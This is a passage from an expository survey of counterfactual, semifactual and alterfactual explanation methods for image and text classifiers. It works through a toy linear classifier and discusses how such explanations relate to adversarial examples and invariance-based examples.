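"Nearest" now means nearest among the codes, and the autoencoder determines which inputs have similar codes. It also limits which images the search can produce. The tree-based classifier described earlier relied on grey pixels at the edge of a digit, and a decoder that never produces such pixels could not reveal that reliance. Also, if glasses and grey hair often occur together in the training photographs, changing the code for one may add the other, whether or not the classifier uses both.

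An autoencoder also rarely rebuilds its input exactly, so some differences between the original and the contrast case may come from decoding rather than from the search. Pawelczyk and colleagues' proof of how close the two searches' results must be assumes exact reconstruction. Anyone using such a pair should compare the contrast case with both the original and its decoded version.

### Pulling towards typical examples

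In *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019), Van Looveren and Klaise searched the input directly, using the objective for pertinent negatives with an added term that draws the search towards the target class. This term is the squared distance between the code of the altered image and a prototype, which is an average of the codes of training examples from the target class, usually those nearest to the original. The term speeds up the search and favours images that resemble known members of that class.

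We can add a similar pull to the toy classifier. Suppose typical negative inputs lie around (1, 6, 0), which we use as the prototype. We look for the point on the boundary with the smallest sum of squared distances to the original (3, 2, 2) and the prototype. That point is (1.4, 4, 0.2).

Feature *b* has doubled from 2 to 4, though its weight is zero. The prototype moved it because negative inputs in the data happen to have a high *b*. The new input gets a negative label and looks more like a typical negative input than (1.56, 2, 0.08) does. But a reader who compares it with the original will probably conclude, wrongly, that *b* matters to the classifier. Setting *b* back to 2 and querying the classifier again would catch the error here.

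### Filtering the attack through a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from images. Its developers add random noise to training images in many small steps and train the network to undo each step. Given a noisy image, it returns a clean one that may differ slightly from the original.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, used this as a filter. They argue that a method for explaining classifiers has to work on any classifier, and that a plain attack is impractical on ordinary ones. Their method, ACE, adds noise to the altered image, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and then passes the result to the classifier. A pattern as faint as the one in the arithmetic above is far weaker than the added noise, so little of it survives. Larger, more structured changes, such as a raised corner of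 the mouth, survive, and the gradient steers the search towards them. Afterwards, ACE restores the parts of the picture that changed little.

During the search, the attack targets the diffusion model and the classifier together. Only a final query shows whether the finished picture also changes the label when given to the classifier alone.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, extended this approach with a method called CECAS. Each step changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that makes the target label more likely, then trims the total change to stay within a limit. They added a penalty for changing "spurious" factors, which correlate with the label in the data but do not determine it.

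To find these factors, Qiao and colleagues train an autoencoder to split the classifier's internal features into two independent parts. One part should have as much influence on the label as possible, and the other is treated as spurious. A separate, small classifier learns to predict the label from the spurious part alone. During the search, the penalty grows if this small classifier's output changes. A second attack, with a Manhattan penalty, marks the pixels that need to change, and the diffusion model blends the altered region into the original photograph.

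The share of images whose label flipped, which is the validity of the method, rose in all five of these comparisons with ACE.

| Change | ACE | CECAS |
|---|---|---|
| smiling or not (celebrity portraits) | 77.5% | 97.9% |
| young or old (celebrity portraits) | 63.5% | 96.2% |
| sorrel horse or zebra | 76.7% | 93.3% |
| cougar or cheetah | 76.7% | 100% |
| Persian or Egyptian cat | 80.0% | 83.3% |

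The images also scored well on most measures of realism and closeness. To approximate human judgement, Qiao and colleagues had the 2024 model GPT-4o rate the images, and its ratings favoured theirs on seven of eight datasets. Neither result tests whether the images reflect what the classifier uses.

In an example from Qiao and colleagues, ACE sometimes added dark patches to the chin when it made young women look old. They attribute the patches to the link between beards and age in photographs of men, and count removing them as an improvement. But the classifier may have learned that link too. If it treats a dark chin as a sign of age, an auditor needs to see the patches.

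Their test of the penalty supports the same conclusion. On the smile task, a stronger penalty made fewer labels flip, and they conclude that many of the earlier flips relied on shortcuts. The drop in flips doesn't prove this, because a stronger penalty makes any search harder. If they are right, the penalty hides part of how the classifier works, and the result shows how the label could change for reasons people approve of.

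### Reflecting the classifier's own features

*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) objects to generative methods on similar grounds. A generator with its own encoder may represent the similarity between images differently from the classifier. The paper's method, Mirror-CFE, takes the direction of change from the classifier itself.

Most image classifiers turn a picture into a list of features and then apply a linear layer to get a score for each class. The boundary between two classes is therefore flat in feature space, even if it is curved in pixel space. Chowdhury and colleagues reflect the original image's features across this boundary, moving them straight through it to the same distance on the other side, where the two classes have swapped scores.

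If we treat the toy inputs as features, this is the step DeepFool takes. The point halfway to the reflection, (1.56, 2, 0.08), is on the boundary, and the reflection, (0.12, 2, −1.84), has a score of −12. The formula in the paper leaves out a division by the length of the weight vector, so it gives these points only if that length is 1.

The reflection has a negative *c*, which no toy input can have. Similarly, in a real network, a point among the features may not belong to any image. Chowdhury and colleagues train a generator to turn the chosen point into a picture. During training, the generator is adjusted so that the classifier gives the picture the scores that the point implies, and so that a second network, trained to tell real photographs from generated ones, classifies it as real.

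At first, the generator was also trained to keep its picture close to the original. It learned to make adversarial examples, which looked like the original but had the target label, even though a second network checked for realism. The requirement was then replaced with one about relative distance. If a point lies twice as far from the original's features as from those of a real target image, the picture generated from it should also be roughly twice as far from the original picture as from the target image.

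The generator can draw a picture for every point along the path, so it can show a gradual transition, including pictures from before the boundary that keep their label. The classifier alone determines the path, but each picture's appearance also depends on the generator, because many pictures can produce nearly the same features and the generator learned from real photographs which one to draw. A cue that the classifier uses but the generator cannot draw will again be missing.

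### Changing the classifier instead

All these remedies restrict the search and leave the classifier unchanged. The alternative is to train a classifier for which an unrestricted search gives readable results.

In adversarial training, each training step first looks for a small change that makes the network's error on an image as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. Madry and colleagues wrote this as a minimum over a maximum:

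min over θ of the average of [max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *t*)],

where θ stands for the weights, *t* for the correct label, *L* for the error and *S* for the permitted changes.

This changes which cues are worth learning. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.03, and some faint texture makes pixels 0.01 brighter in one class. The attacker can erase or even reverse the texture, so relying on it increases the worst-case error. A dark stroke that changes pixels by 0.8 survives any permitted attack. Training therefore pushes the network away from faint patterns and towards strong ones, which are also the ones people can see. But the faint texture did carry information, so giving it up can reduce accuracy.

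According to Woods and colleagues, Tsipras and colleagues were the first to show that adversarial examples for such networks contain recognisable features of the target class. They used changes much larger than needed to flip the label.

Woods and colleagues set out to use such images as explanations. They made their networks robust mainly by adding a training penalty that keeps the scores from changing quickly as the input changes. For a linear score, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector *w*, so halving the weights while keeping the score the same doubles the distance. On one of their robust networks, attacking a photograph of a sandwich towards "horse" added legs, and attacking it towards "doughnut" put a hole where the bun had a wrinkle. Their robust ImageNet network had not labelled a photograph of a cat "tabby", and an attack towards that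 label strengthened the stripes and whiskers, which suggested that these had been too faint.

These pictures are not strictly different-label cases, because Woods and colleagues fixed the size of the change in advance and looked for the change of that size with the greatest effect. They had found that even on their robust networks, the boundary was sometimes so close to the original that the change needed to reach it showed nothing. In the sandwich example, the average change per pixel was 0.075, almost six times the level they describe as generally indistinguishable from the original. Such a picture shows what would raise a class's score, but it may overstate how large a change is needed to alter the label.

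The loss of accuracy was considerable. On CIFAR-10, their robust network labelled 68.4% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 90.9% for an adversarially trained network from Madry's group. Their network outperformed that one only when the attacker could make changes larger than about 0.013 per pixel.

A readable change found on a robust network also explains only that network. If a hospital uses an ordinary classifier, it would learn little about that classifier by training a robust one on the same X-rays and explaining the robust one's decisions, because the ordinary one may rely on faint patterns that robust training teaches a network to ignore. The hospital would have to switch to the robust classifier and accept any loss of accuracy. In return, the search would need no generative model, and the changed image would depend only on the original and the classifier.

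In *Counterfactual Training* (January 2026), Altmeyer and colleagues made readable counterfactuals an explicit goal of training. Their method generates counterfactuals during training and adjusts the network so that these become plausible and respect limits on which features a person can change. They report that the resulting networks give better counterfactuals and are more robust to adversarial attacks. The gain in robustness is more informative than the gain in plausibility, which the networks were trained for, because it suggests that plausibility and robustness support each other.

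### Minimal edits to text

Text classifiers turn words into lists of numbers. A program can compute a gradient for those numbers, but a small step along it usually produces numbers that don't correspond to any word. The search therefore has to choose among discrete edits, and distance usually means the number of words or characters inserted, deleted or replaced.

Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack HotFlip (2017) uses the gradient to estimate which single-character replacement would increase the classifier's error most. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label from world news to science and technology. Unlike the noise in a photograph, this change is easy to see, but it is no more helpful as an explanation because the misspelling has nothing to do with science.

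Removing words, as Martens and Provost did, avoids odd spellings but often leaves broken sentences, and it cannot show which added word would have changed the label. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing* (2021), Ross, Marasović and Peters had a language model write replacements instead. They first trained the model to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. To explain a decision, their program removes the words to which the classifier is most sensitive, as measured by its gradient, has the model fill the gaps for the target label, and runs the classifier on the result. It repeats this with more or fewer gaps to find a small edit that flips the label. In a film review, such an edit might replace "dull" with "gripping" and change nothing else.

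The language model keeps the edited text fluent, as the generator keeps edited images realistic. But because it rarely proposes misspellings such as "mooP", a classifier that reacts to misspellings will appear to react only to meaning.

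## How different inputs with the same label are found

Replacing "dull" with "gripping" shows a reader something the classifier reacts to. A same-label case should show how much of the input can change without changing the label. The reasoning resembles Mill's method of agreement, the counterpart of his method of difference. In the method of agreement, an investigator compares cases that share an effect and looks for what else they have in common.

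One way to find such a case is to reverse the earlier search and look for the furthest input with the same label. On the toy classifier, this search returns (10, 10, 10), which has a score of 65 and is a Euclidean distance of 13.3 from the original, (3, 2, 2). This is the corner of the input space furthest from the original, so the search would return it for any classifier that labels it positive. All three features have changed as much as they can, so the pair does not distinguish *b*, which has a weight of zero, from *a* and *c*.

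The picture furthest from a given photograph has every dark pixel turned white and every bright pixel turned black. If an ordinary network gives that picture a different label, a faint adversarial change will often restore the photograph's label while barely reducing the distance. The search would then return a high-contrast negative of the original photograph.

A useful search therefore needs a further constraint. The two established kinds of same-label case both limit how the input can move relative to the decision boundary. A semifactual moves towards the boundary without crossing it ("even if X, still P"). An alterfactual changes the input as much as possible while keeping its distance to the boundary fixed ("no matter what X is, P").

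### Even if: moving towards the boundary

For the toy input, "even if *c* had been 0, the label would still have been positive" is a true semifactual. The classifier does use *c*, but the semifactual shows that the label does not depend on *c* alone.

Researchers disagree about what else a semifactual needs. *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (Kenny and Huang, 2023) accepts any modified input that stays in its class, which would include (10, 10, 10). *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) describes semifactual methods as keeping the overall change small. But *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023), a survey, holds that a semifactual is better the further it is from the original and the closer it is to the boundary.

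On the toy classifier, following that last advice literally leads to an input such as (0, 10, 1.26), which has a score of 0.04 and lies 8.6 away from the original. Most of that distance comes from *b*, which the search raised to its maximum because this adds distance without any drawback. A reader who sees all three features change cannot tell which one brought the input to the edge. Aryal and Keane's requirements guard against this by limiting the input to few changes, ideally one.

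Their list also includes robustness of the label around the semifactual, which conflicts with closeness to the boundary. Lowering *c* by another 0.01 would make (0, 10, 1.26) negative. An applicant who is told "even if you borrowed this much, we would still accept" might reasonably expect some margin.

### Arguing from a stronger case

The oldest methods retrieve a real case instead of generating one. In *Testing Most Distant Neighbor (MDN) Variants for Semi-Factual Explanations in XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2024) describe a patient, John, who has a fever of 100.5°F. A decision system recommends releasing him from hospital. The most similar past patient, Billy, went home with 100.1°F. Matt, who went home with 102°F, is a better example because if he was well enough to leave, then surely John is. This is an *a fortiori* argument, which goes from a stronger case to a weaker one.

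The argument assumes that a higher fever always counts against release. A trained classifier might not follow that rule, even if doctors believe it, and could release patients at 102°F while keeping some at 101°F. Matt may also be younger than John, or healthier in other respects. It is not obvious how to apply the argument to pixels, because a brighter pixel does not consistently count for or against a label.

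Doyle and colleagues introduced the approach to AI in 2004, according to Aryal and Keane's survey. Their program took the cases nearest to the query and ranked them by how convincing each feature difference would be. People had to write these rankings by hand for every class, and the researchers had to revise them halfway through one user test.

Later methods needed less hand-coding. In 2006, Cummins and Bridge published KLEOR, which first finds the nearest recorded case with a different label and uses it as a guide. The simplest of its three versions returns the same-label case most similar to that guide. The second also requires the returned case to be closer to the query than the guide is, and the third looks for one that lies between the query and the guide on as many features as possible. In 2009, Nugent and colleagues instead fitted a simple linear classifier to the cases around the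 query and returned the neighbour closest to that classifier's decision boundary.

Aryal and Keane added a deliberately naive method, Most Distant Neighbours, as a benchmark. For each feature in turn, it scores the recorded cases with the same label by

(number of matching features) / (total number of features) + (difference on the chosen feature) / (largest such difference available),

and it returns the case with the highest score on any feature. The program computes the largest difference separately for cases above and below the query.

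This score can rate inputs as equally good when only one of them is a proper "even if". Suppose the toy classifier's data contain (3, 10, 2), (10, 2, 2) and (0, 2, 2), all labelled positive. Each scores 2/3 + 1, because it matches the original on two of the three features and differs as much as possible on the other. But the first changes an irrelevant feature, which makes it a "no matter what", and the second moves away from the boundary. The third is the proper "even if", because it moves towards the boundary, where the classifier's own score is only 3.

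In the survey's benchmark, the five methods explained every case in seven tabular datasets. Most Distant Neighbours came first on three of six measures. All three reward distance from the query, and one was the method's own scoring function. The local linear method came a close second. The KLEOR versions did best at finding cases close to the nearest case with a different label, which is what they search for. Most Distant Neighbours did poorly at keeping the number of changed features low, and in three datasets every case it returned fell into the worst band.

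The 2024 follow-up tested nine variants meant to fix this, some of which reward matching features more heavily. On a dataset about income, the share of returned cases that differed from the query in a single feature rose from 3% to 28%, while their average distance from the query fell from 0.39 to 0.24. On the other six datasets, no method reached 7%. Real people rarely differ in only one respect, so a retrieved case, though genuine, nearly always differs from the query in several features and doesn't give the reader a controlled comparison.

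### PIECE: stopping before the label changes

Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, extended semifactuals to image classifiers. Their method, PIECE, is based on how people imagine alternatives to an accident, by replacing what was exceptional with what is normal. For example, people told that Bill died in a car crash on an unusual route home tend to say that he might have lived if he had taken his normal route.

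PIECE works on the features that the network computes just before its final layer. It first chooses a rival label. If the network misclassified the image, the rival is the correct label. Otherwise, PIECE pushes the image away from its current label and uses the first different label it reaches as the rival.

The program then estimates how each feature is distributed among the training images that the network assigns to the rival label. A feature of the original counts as exceptional if a value like its own has a probability below 5% in that distribution. PIECE replaces exceptional features with their expected values for the rival label, starting with the least probable, but only where the replacement moves the image closer to that label. If it replaces all of them, the result is a different-label case. To get a semifactual, it stops just before the replacement that would change the label.

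We can treat the toy inputs as features and reuse (1, 6, 0) from the prototype example as the typical negative input. PIECE does not change *b* because it has no weight, whereas *b* doubled in the prototype example. If *c* is the most exceptional feature, the first replacement gives (3, 2, 0), with a score of 4. The next replacement would lower *a* to 1 and the score to −2, so the semifactual is (3, 2, 0).

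In a real network, the edited features must then be turned into a picture. PIECE does this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator that produces pictures and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. PIECE searches for a generated picture whose features are as close as possible to the edited ones. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes an earlier version that instead retrieved the training image nearest to the edited features. PIECE decides when to stop by checking the label of the edited features. Because the picture only approximates those features, the network may label it differently, so users should also query the network on the finished picture.

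One of the resulting semifactuals shows a 9 whose loop has opened so far that it resembles a 4, though the network would still label it "9". A viewer can see both the change and its direction.

Kenny and Keane tested PIECE on 60 correctly classified MNIST digits against two methods that follow the gradient towards the rival label and stop just before the label changes. They scored each semifactual by the Manhattan distance between its pixels and the original's, counting larger distances as better. PIECE's images were significantly further from the originals, whether it made all its permitted replacements or only a quarter of them.

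This is weak evidence that PIECE gives better explanations. The methods it was compared with were adapted from ones designed to make small changes. For one misclassified 8, Kenny and Keane show that such a method could correct the label without any change a person could detect, even though it also searched a GAN's codes. The measure also gives higher scores to more distant inputs, whatever the direction, so on the toy classifier it would rank (10, 10, 10) above every true semifactual. Kenny and Keane also found that larger changes made the images less plausible on some of their measures.

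PIECE and KLEOR both find a semifactual by first choosing where the label would change. *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (2024) therefore groups them as "counterfactual-guided" methods. Using a counterfactual narrows the search, but it makes the explanation depend on which alternative label is chosen. For example, changing a 9 toward a 4 opens its loop, while changing it toward another digit would require different edits.

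### Choosing changes that someone wants

Some true semifactuals do the listener a disservice. An applicant who is told "Even if you doubled your income, we would still refuse the loan" does not learn what would change the decision. Aryal and Keane review psychological experiments by McCloy and Byrne in which "even if" statements led people to see a weaker causal link between an event and its outcome. An applicant might therefore accept a refusal they had good grounds to contest.

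Kenny and Huang respond by explaining favourable decisions. A bank could tell an accepted applicant that it would still lend the money if she halved her down-payment. Their search maximises "gain", the benefit of a change to the person, weighted by how plausible the altered case is. It requires robustness and favours a varied set of suggestions. It can also account for causal links between features, so that changing one also changes those that depend on it.

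The search favors changes that benefit the applicant, whether the feature being changed has a large weight or none. The result is useful advice about one decision, but the size of the permitted change is weak evidence of how much the feature matters.

Kenny and Huang also distinguish semifactuals from sufficient reasons. A semifactual shows the label for one altered input, with no guarantee about others. If the only features a person can act on are those in the sufficient reason, holding them fixed leaves no features to change in a semifactual.

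### No matter what: keeping the distance fixed

Alterfactuals are meant to show what a classifier ignores. Mertes and colleagues proposed them in 2022 using an imaginary classifier, and in 2024 built a generator for real classifiers. Their example is a credit system that refuses someone a loan. The explanation "With a higher income you would have got the loan" could be true even if the system also penalises skin colour. The alterfactual "No matter what your skin colour is, the decision would be the same" would, if true, rule that out.

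Let *M* be the classifier, *B* its decision boundary and *d* a distance. Mertes and colleagues define an alterfactual of *x* as the input *x*′ that maximises *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to

*d*(*x*′, *B*) = *d*(*x*, *B*) and *M*(*x*′) = *M*(*x*).

In the toy classifier, an input's distance from the plane 3*a* + 4*c* = 5 is its score divided by 5, so keeping that distance at 2.4 on the positive side keeps the score at 12. This excludes (10, 10, 10). It allows the intended answer, (3, 10, 2), in which only *b* has changed, but it also allows other inputs.

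| Input | Features changed | Distance from the original | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | *a*, *b*, *c* | 13.3 | 65 |
| (3, 10, 2) | *b* | 8.0 | 12 |
| (5.67, 2, 0) | *a*, *c* | 3.3 | 12 |
| (0, 10, 4.25) | *a*, *b*, *c* | 8.8 | 12 |

In (5.67, 2, 0), the rise in *a* exactly offsets the fall in *c*. Both features are relevant, and the irrelevant feature is unchanged. A reader who trusted this alterfactual would wrongly conclude that *a* and *c* are irrelevant and that the unchanged feature is relevant.

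The last row is a more serious problem for the definition, because (0, 10, 4.25) is the furthest input that satisfies it. The search moves *b* to its maximum, then gains a little more distance by changing *a* and *c* so that their effects offset each other. Even a perfect search would therefore not return the intended answer. Requiring *a* and *c* to stay fixed would fix this, but someone would have to know already what the alterfactual is supposed to show.

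A second gap remains when only one feature changes. Suppose we replace the term 0*b* with (*b* − 6)² − 16. The score is then 12 both when *b* is 2 and when *b* is 10, its maximum, so changing *b* from 2 to 10 leaves the score and label unchanged. But when *b* is 6, the score is −4 and the label is negative. One altered input tests only one value of *b*, so it can't show that the label stays the same "no matter what" *b* is.

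### Generating alterfactual images

Mertes and colleagues' generator is also part of a GAN. It takes an image and some random numbers and returns an altered image. Its training minimises a sum of four terms.

The first term is the adversarial loss. The discriminator receives a picture and a label, and learns to distinguish real pictures, paired with the labels the classifier gave them, from generated ones. The generator's loss on this term is low when its picture looks like a real member of the class. The second term penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on the altered and original images.

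The third term uses the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 for identical pictures. Mertes and colleagues reward high similarity when they use the same design to generate cases with a different label. For alterfactuals, they reverse the term to reward low similarity.

The fourth term penalises any difference between the original image's estimated distance to the boundary and the altered image's. Nobody can compute this distance directly for a large network, so Mertes and colleagues estimated it with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. They trained it to predict the network's label from the features in the network's second-to-last layer, then used the distance to its flat boundary, which is easy to calculate. They cite work showing that, under certain conditions, a network's last layer comes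 to resemble such a machine.

They concede that an unchanged distance does not guarantee that only irrelevant features changed, though they found it a good indicator in their experiments. In the toy classifier, (5.67, 2, 0) is a counterexample. The boundary is exactly flat and the distances are exact, so this input would incur no penalty. Since the problem arises without any approximation, a better approximation of the boundary cannot remove it.

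Mertes and colleagues tested the generator on a small network that told ankle boots from sneakers in the Fashion-MNIST dataset with 96.7% accuracy. The alterfactuals kept their label 96.2% of the time and had an average similarity of 0.32 to the original. The different-label cases received the other label 87.7% of the time and had an average similarity of 0.90. The alterfactuals changed the shoe's colour or the width of the boot shaft, while the different-label cases added or removed the shaft.

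These figures show that the generator can change a picture a great deal without changing its label, but not that colour is irrelevant to the network. For their user study, the researchers chose which features to treat as irrelevant based on their own experience with the classifier and two popular methods that estimate each feature's contribution. They acknowledge that this does not prove the features are irrelevant.

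They also trained generators on three other datasets without the boundary term, so that the method would not need access to the network's inner layers.

| Dataset | Kept the label | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, with boundary term | 96.2% | 0.32 |
| MNIST digits 3 and 8 | 95.9% | 0.425 |
| faces with masks, colour | 84.3% | 0.091 |
| faces with masks, grey | 48.9% | 0.002 |

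The datasets and training times differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of the missing term. In the last row, the classifier judged whether each mask was worn correctly, and the generator changed everything except the mask. More than half of the pictures changed label, so either the rest of the picture mattered or the mask had changed in a way that is hard to see. This is a reason for caution about the interpretation of Mertes and colleagues, who take the generator's changes as an indication that everything except the mask is irrelevant.

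### Opposite words

Changes are easier to see in text, but making a sentence "as different as possible" can turn it into nonsense. *NoMatterXAI* (Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, 2024) gives "today is school" as a possible alteration of "today is Monday". Its method replaces a word only with an opposite from the same field of meaning, such as "Republicans" with "Democrats".

The program removes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls. Starting with the words that mattered least, it then gets an opposite for each from either ConceptNet, a database of relations between words, or the 2023 model GPT-3.5 Turbo. It keeps a replacement if the label stays the same, its probability remains within five percentage points of the original, and the sentence stays similar enough in context. It also rejects replacements that create double negatives, because these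 could restore the original meaning.

Testing words one at a time can miss redundant evidence, such as "awful" and "terrible" in the same review. The program keeps each accepted replacement when it tests the next word, so it may accept an opposite for "awful" while "terrible" is still in the review, then reject an opposite for "terrible". The reader would conclude that "awful" does not matter, but if the program had tested "terrible" first, the reader would have concluded the same about "terrible".

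Nguyen and colleagues measure how often the method succeeds, which they call fidelity. They report fidelity of up to 95% across several datasets and three language models from before 2020 (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa). The versions that replaced a single word reached 78% with ConceptNet and 71% with GPT-3.5 Turbo on a gender-bias dataset with DistilBERT.

In a bias audit, the rejected replacements matter at least as much as the accepted ones. If swapping "he" for "she" changes the probability by ten points, the program discards the swap and looks for another word. It may then return a harmless alterfactual about the weather. An auditor testing for gender bias should make the "he" to "she" swap in many texts and record every result, including those the program would reject.

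### When people see a different class

All these methods are designed to keep the altered input recognisable as a member of its class. Without this restriction, a same-label search can find inputs that people would classify differently. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. They are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, because the label people would give changes while the network's stays the same.

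There are so many candidates because these classifiers have more input values than output scores. The toy classifier turns three numbers into one score, so a plane of inputs shares the score of 12. An ImageNet classifier might turn 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 scores. Keeping all 1,000 scores the same still typically leaves more than 149,000 independent directions in which the picture can change.

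To find different images with the same class scores, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers and classifies the image using only the first 1,000, which are the class scores. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the scores of the first.

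The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, which was competitive for its time. Two standard designs, VGG19 and ResNet-50, had error rates of 28.7% and 24.7%. The researchers found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152, where they used gradients to match the scores approximately.

Such a picture has the same scores as the original but differs in almost everything a person can see, so it nearly meets the definition of an alterfactual. The pair proves only that this combination of changes did not affect the scores. It does not show that the network ignores the visible content, because many relevant changes may have cancelled out, as with (5.67, 2, 0).

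Jacobsen and colleagues trace part of the problem to training, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest. To demonstrate this, they added a single pixel to each MNIST digit, whose position indicated the class. Networks trained on these images made no errors on them. When they removed the pixel, a ResNet misclassified 73.8% of the digits and the reversible network 57.1%. A modified training objective, which discourages the network from leaving information about the class in the ignored numbers, reduced the reversible network's error to 34.7%.

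### A limit on distance, and what it costs

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that an unrestricted search for invariance-based examples has a trivial solution. Given an 8, any other digit that the network mistakes for an 8 will do. They therefore looked for small changes that change which digit people see.

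One program takes an MNIST digit and finds the closest training image of another digit, allowing for slight shifts and rotations. It then applies all or part of the difference to the original. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. An attempt succeeded if at least 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded for 37% of images, and people who made the changes by hand succeeded for 88%.

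The researchers then gave the images to a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. The network agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of the handmade ones. Because the guarantee held, the network had to keep answering "3" even after the picture had become a 5.

Suppose the nearest input that people would label differently lies at distance ε from the original. Pixel distance matches human judgement poorly, so some inputs further away than ε still belong to the original class. A network that keeps its label only within ε may get those inputs wrong, but one that keeps its label beyond ε will get the input that people label differently wrong. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure without this conflict would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier,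 because anyone who had it could classify any input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

Adversarial training has a drawback as a source of readable contrast cases. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to withstand small changes were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Such a network may give clearer different-label cases but, for the same reason, ignore some changes that people consider decisive. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this conflict on MNIST because in 2020 it was the only image task on which networks withstood sizeable changes.

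### Two ways for a comparison to fail

If no other constraints are added, a search for similar inputs with different labels tends to return a change that nobody can see. A search for different inputs with the same label tends to return a picture that nobody can recognise, as often happens with "model metamers", images synthesised to match a network's internal activity. The network does assign these labels, but the pairs fail as explanations because the viewer cannot find the difference in the first case or what the two pictures have in common in the second.

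Jacobsen and colleagues show that the same image can be either an ordinary adversarial example or an invariance-based one, depending on the original it is paired with. Suppose people call an image a cat and the network calls it a dog. If the original is a cat photograph that the network labels correctly, the image is an ordinary adversarial example, and the pair suggests that the network reacts to too much. If the original is a photograph of a dog, the image is an invariance-based example, and the pair suggests that the network reacts to too little, even though the error is the same.

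As with different-label cases, a generator can make a same-label pair readable but also hide such an error. If the network that Mertes and colleagues tested also labels some sneakers "ankle boot", their alterfactuals are unlikely to show it, because the discriminator penalises pictures that don't look like typical ankle boots.

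## Whether an adversarial example is an explanation

People use generators, prototypes and diffusion filters to keep the search for a case with a different label from ending at an adversarial example. They assume that an adversarial example is not the explanation they want. But Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations, described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name".

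### A true statement about the network

The statement "With these pixel values, the network would have answered 'ostrich'" is true, and anyone who can run the network can check it. The case for accepting it as an explanation is that the network does react to such changes. A generator that never draws faint patterns hides the network's sensitivity to them without reducing it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) object on these grounds to methods with built-in assumptions about what an explanation should look like, arguing that such methods hide features that help an ordinary network predict the label. They conclude that explanations of these networks cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people unless the training changes.

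Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons for setting adversarial examples apart from explanations, and Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both. The first was that attacks use unsuitable distance measures, which spread the change over many pixels. But Su and colleagues built attacks that alter a single pixel, and in most cases this changed the label. A viewer can see the altered pixel without knowing why it matters. The second reason was that an adversarial image does not belong to a possible world. Browne and Swift reply that such images can still fool a network when printed and photographed with a poor camera, and that an attacker may plant one.

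So an adversarial example is neither false nor impossible. But an explanation needs more than truth, since a pair with correct labels can still suggest a false reason, as the prototype example did for *b*. The disagreement is about what else a contrast case needs.

### Misclassification and closeness

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples cannot be the same objects, even though the same search finds both. A classifier that labels every input correctly would have no adversarial examples, because an adversarial example must be misclassified. It would still have counterfactuals, since the search could start from an image of a 3 and find a similar-looking 9, which shows what would have had to differ for the label to be 9.

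He therefore defines a counterfactual to *x* as an input with a different label at the smallest possible distance from *x*. An adversarial example also needs a different label, but it only has to lie within a chosen distance ε of *x*, and its new label must be wrong. The right label is usually the one that human experts would give.

An attacker can be less strict about distance, because a more distant example still fools the network and may fool others as well. In an explanation, an unnecessary change suggests a false cause. Freiesleben imagines two approved applications that differ only in gender. One is the nearest to a rejected applicant's, and the other is slightly further away. If the bank shows her the second, gender will look like a reason for the rejection, although changing it has no effect on the decision.

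His loan case is harder to fit to the definitions. He calls the applicant's false claim to own two more pets an adversarial example. The approval must then be wrong, but it is unclear what would make it wrong, since nobody knows yet whether she would repay. Browne and Swift point out that in loan and bail decisions the prediction itself settles the outcome, so there is no independent truth to compare it with. Someone who really owned the extra pets would also give the classifier the same input, so the definition has to treat both applicants alike, though only one lied.

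As a possible fix, Freiesleben suggests that a change could count as adversarial if it alters a causally irrelevant feature and so unjustly sways the prediction. The pet example would then qualify even if no one knew who repays, provided that owning pets has no effect on repayment. He concedes that causal models are very hard to obtain and may be unsuitable for describing pixels.

The digit case suits the definitions better. A postal service uses a network to read handwritten digits and pays the sender €5 for each misdirected letter. A fraudster adds dots around a 0, and the network reads it as a 5. People still see a 0, so the label is wrong and the image is adversarial. Freiesleben contrasts this with a counterfactual in which changes to the lower-left line of a 6 turn it into a 5. That image comes from Van Looveren and Klaise, whose prototype method gives up some closeness to make the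 result look typical. The image is therefore probably not the nearest input with another label, which by his strict definition means it is not a counterfactual. He allows that such cases may still be relevant explanations.

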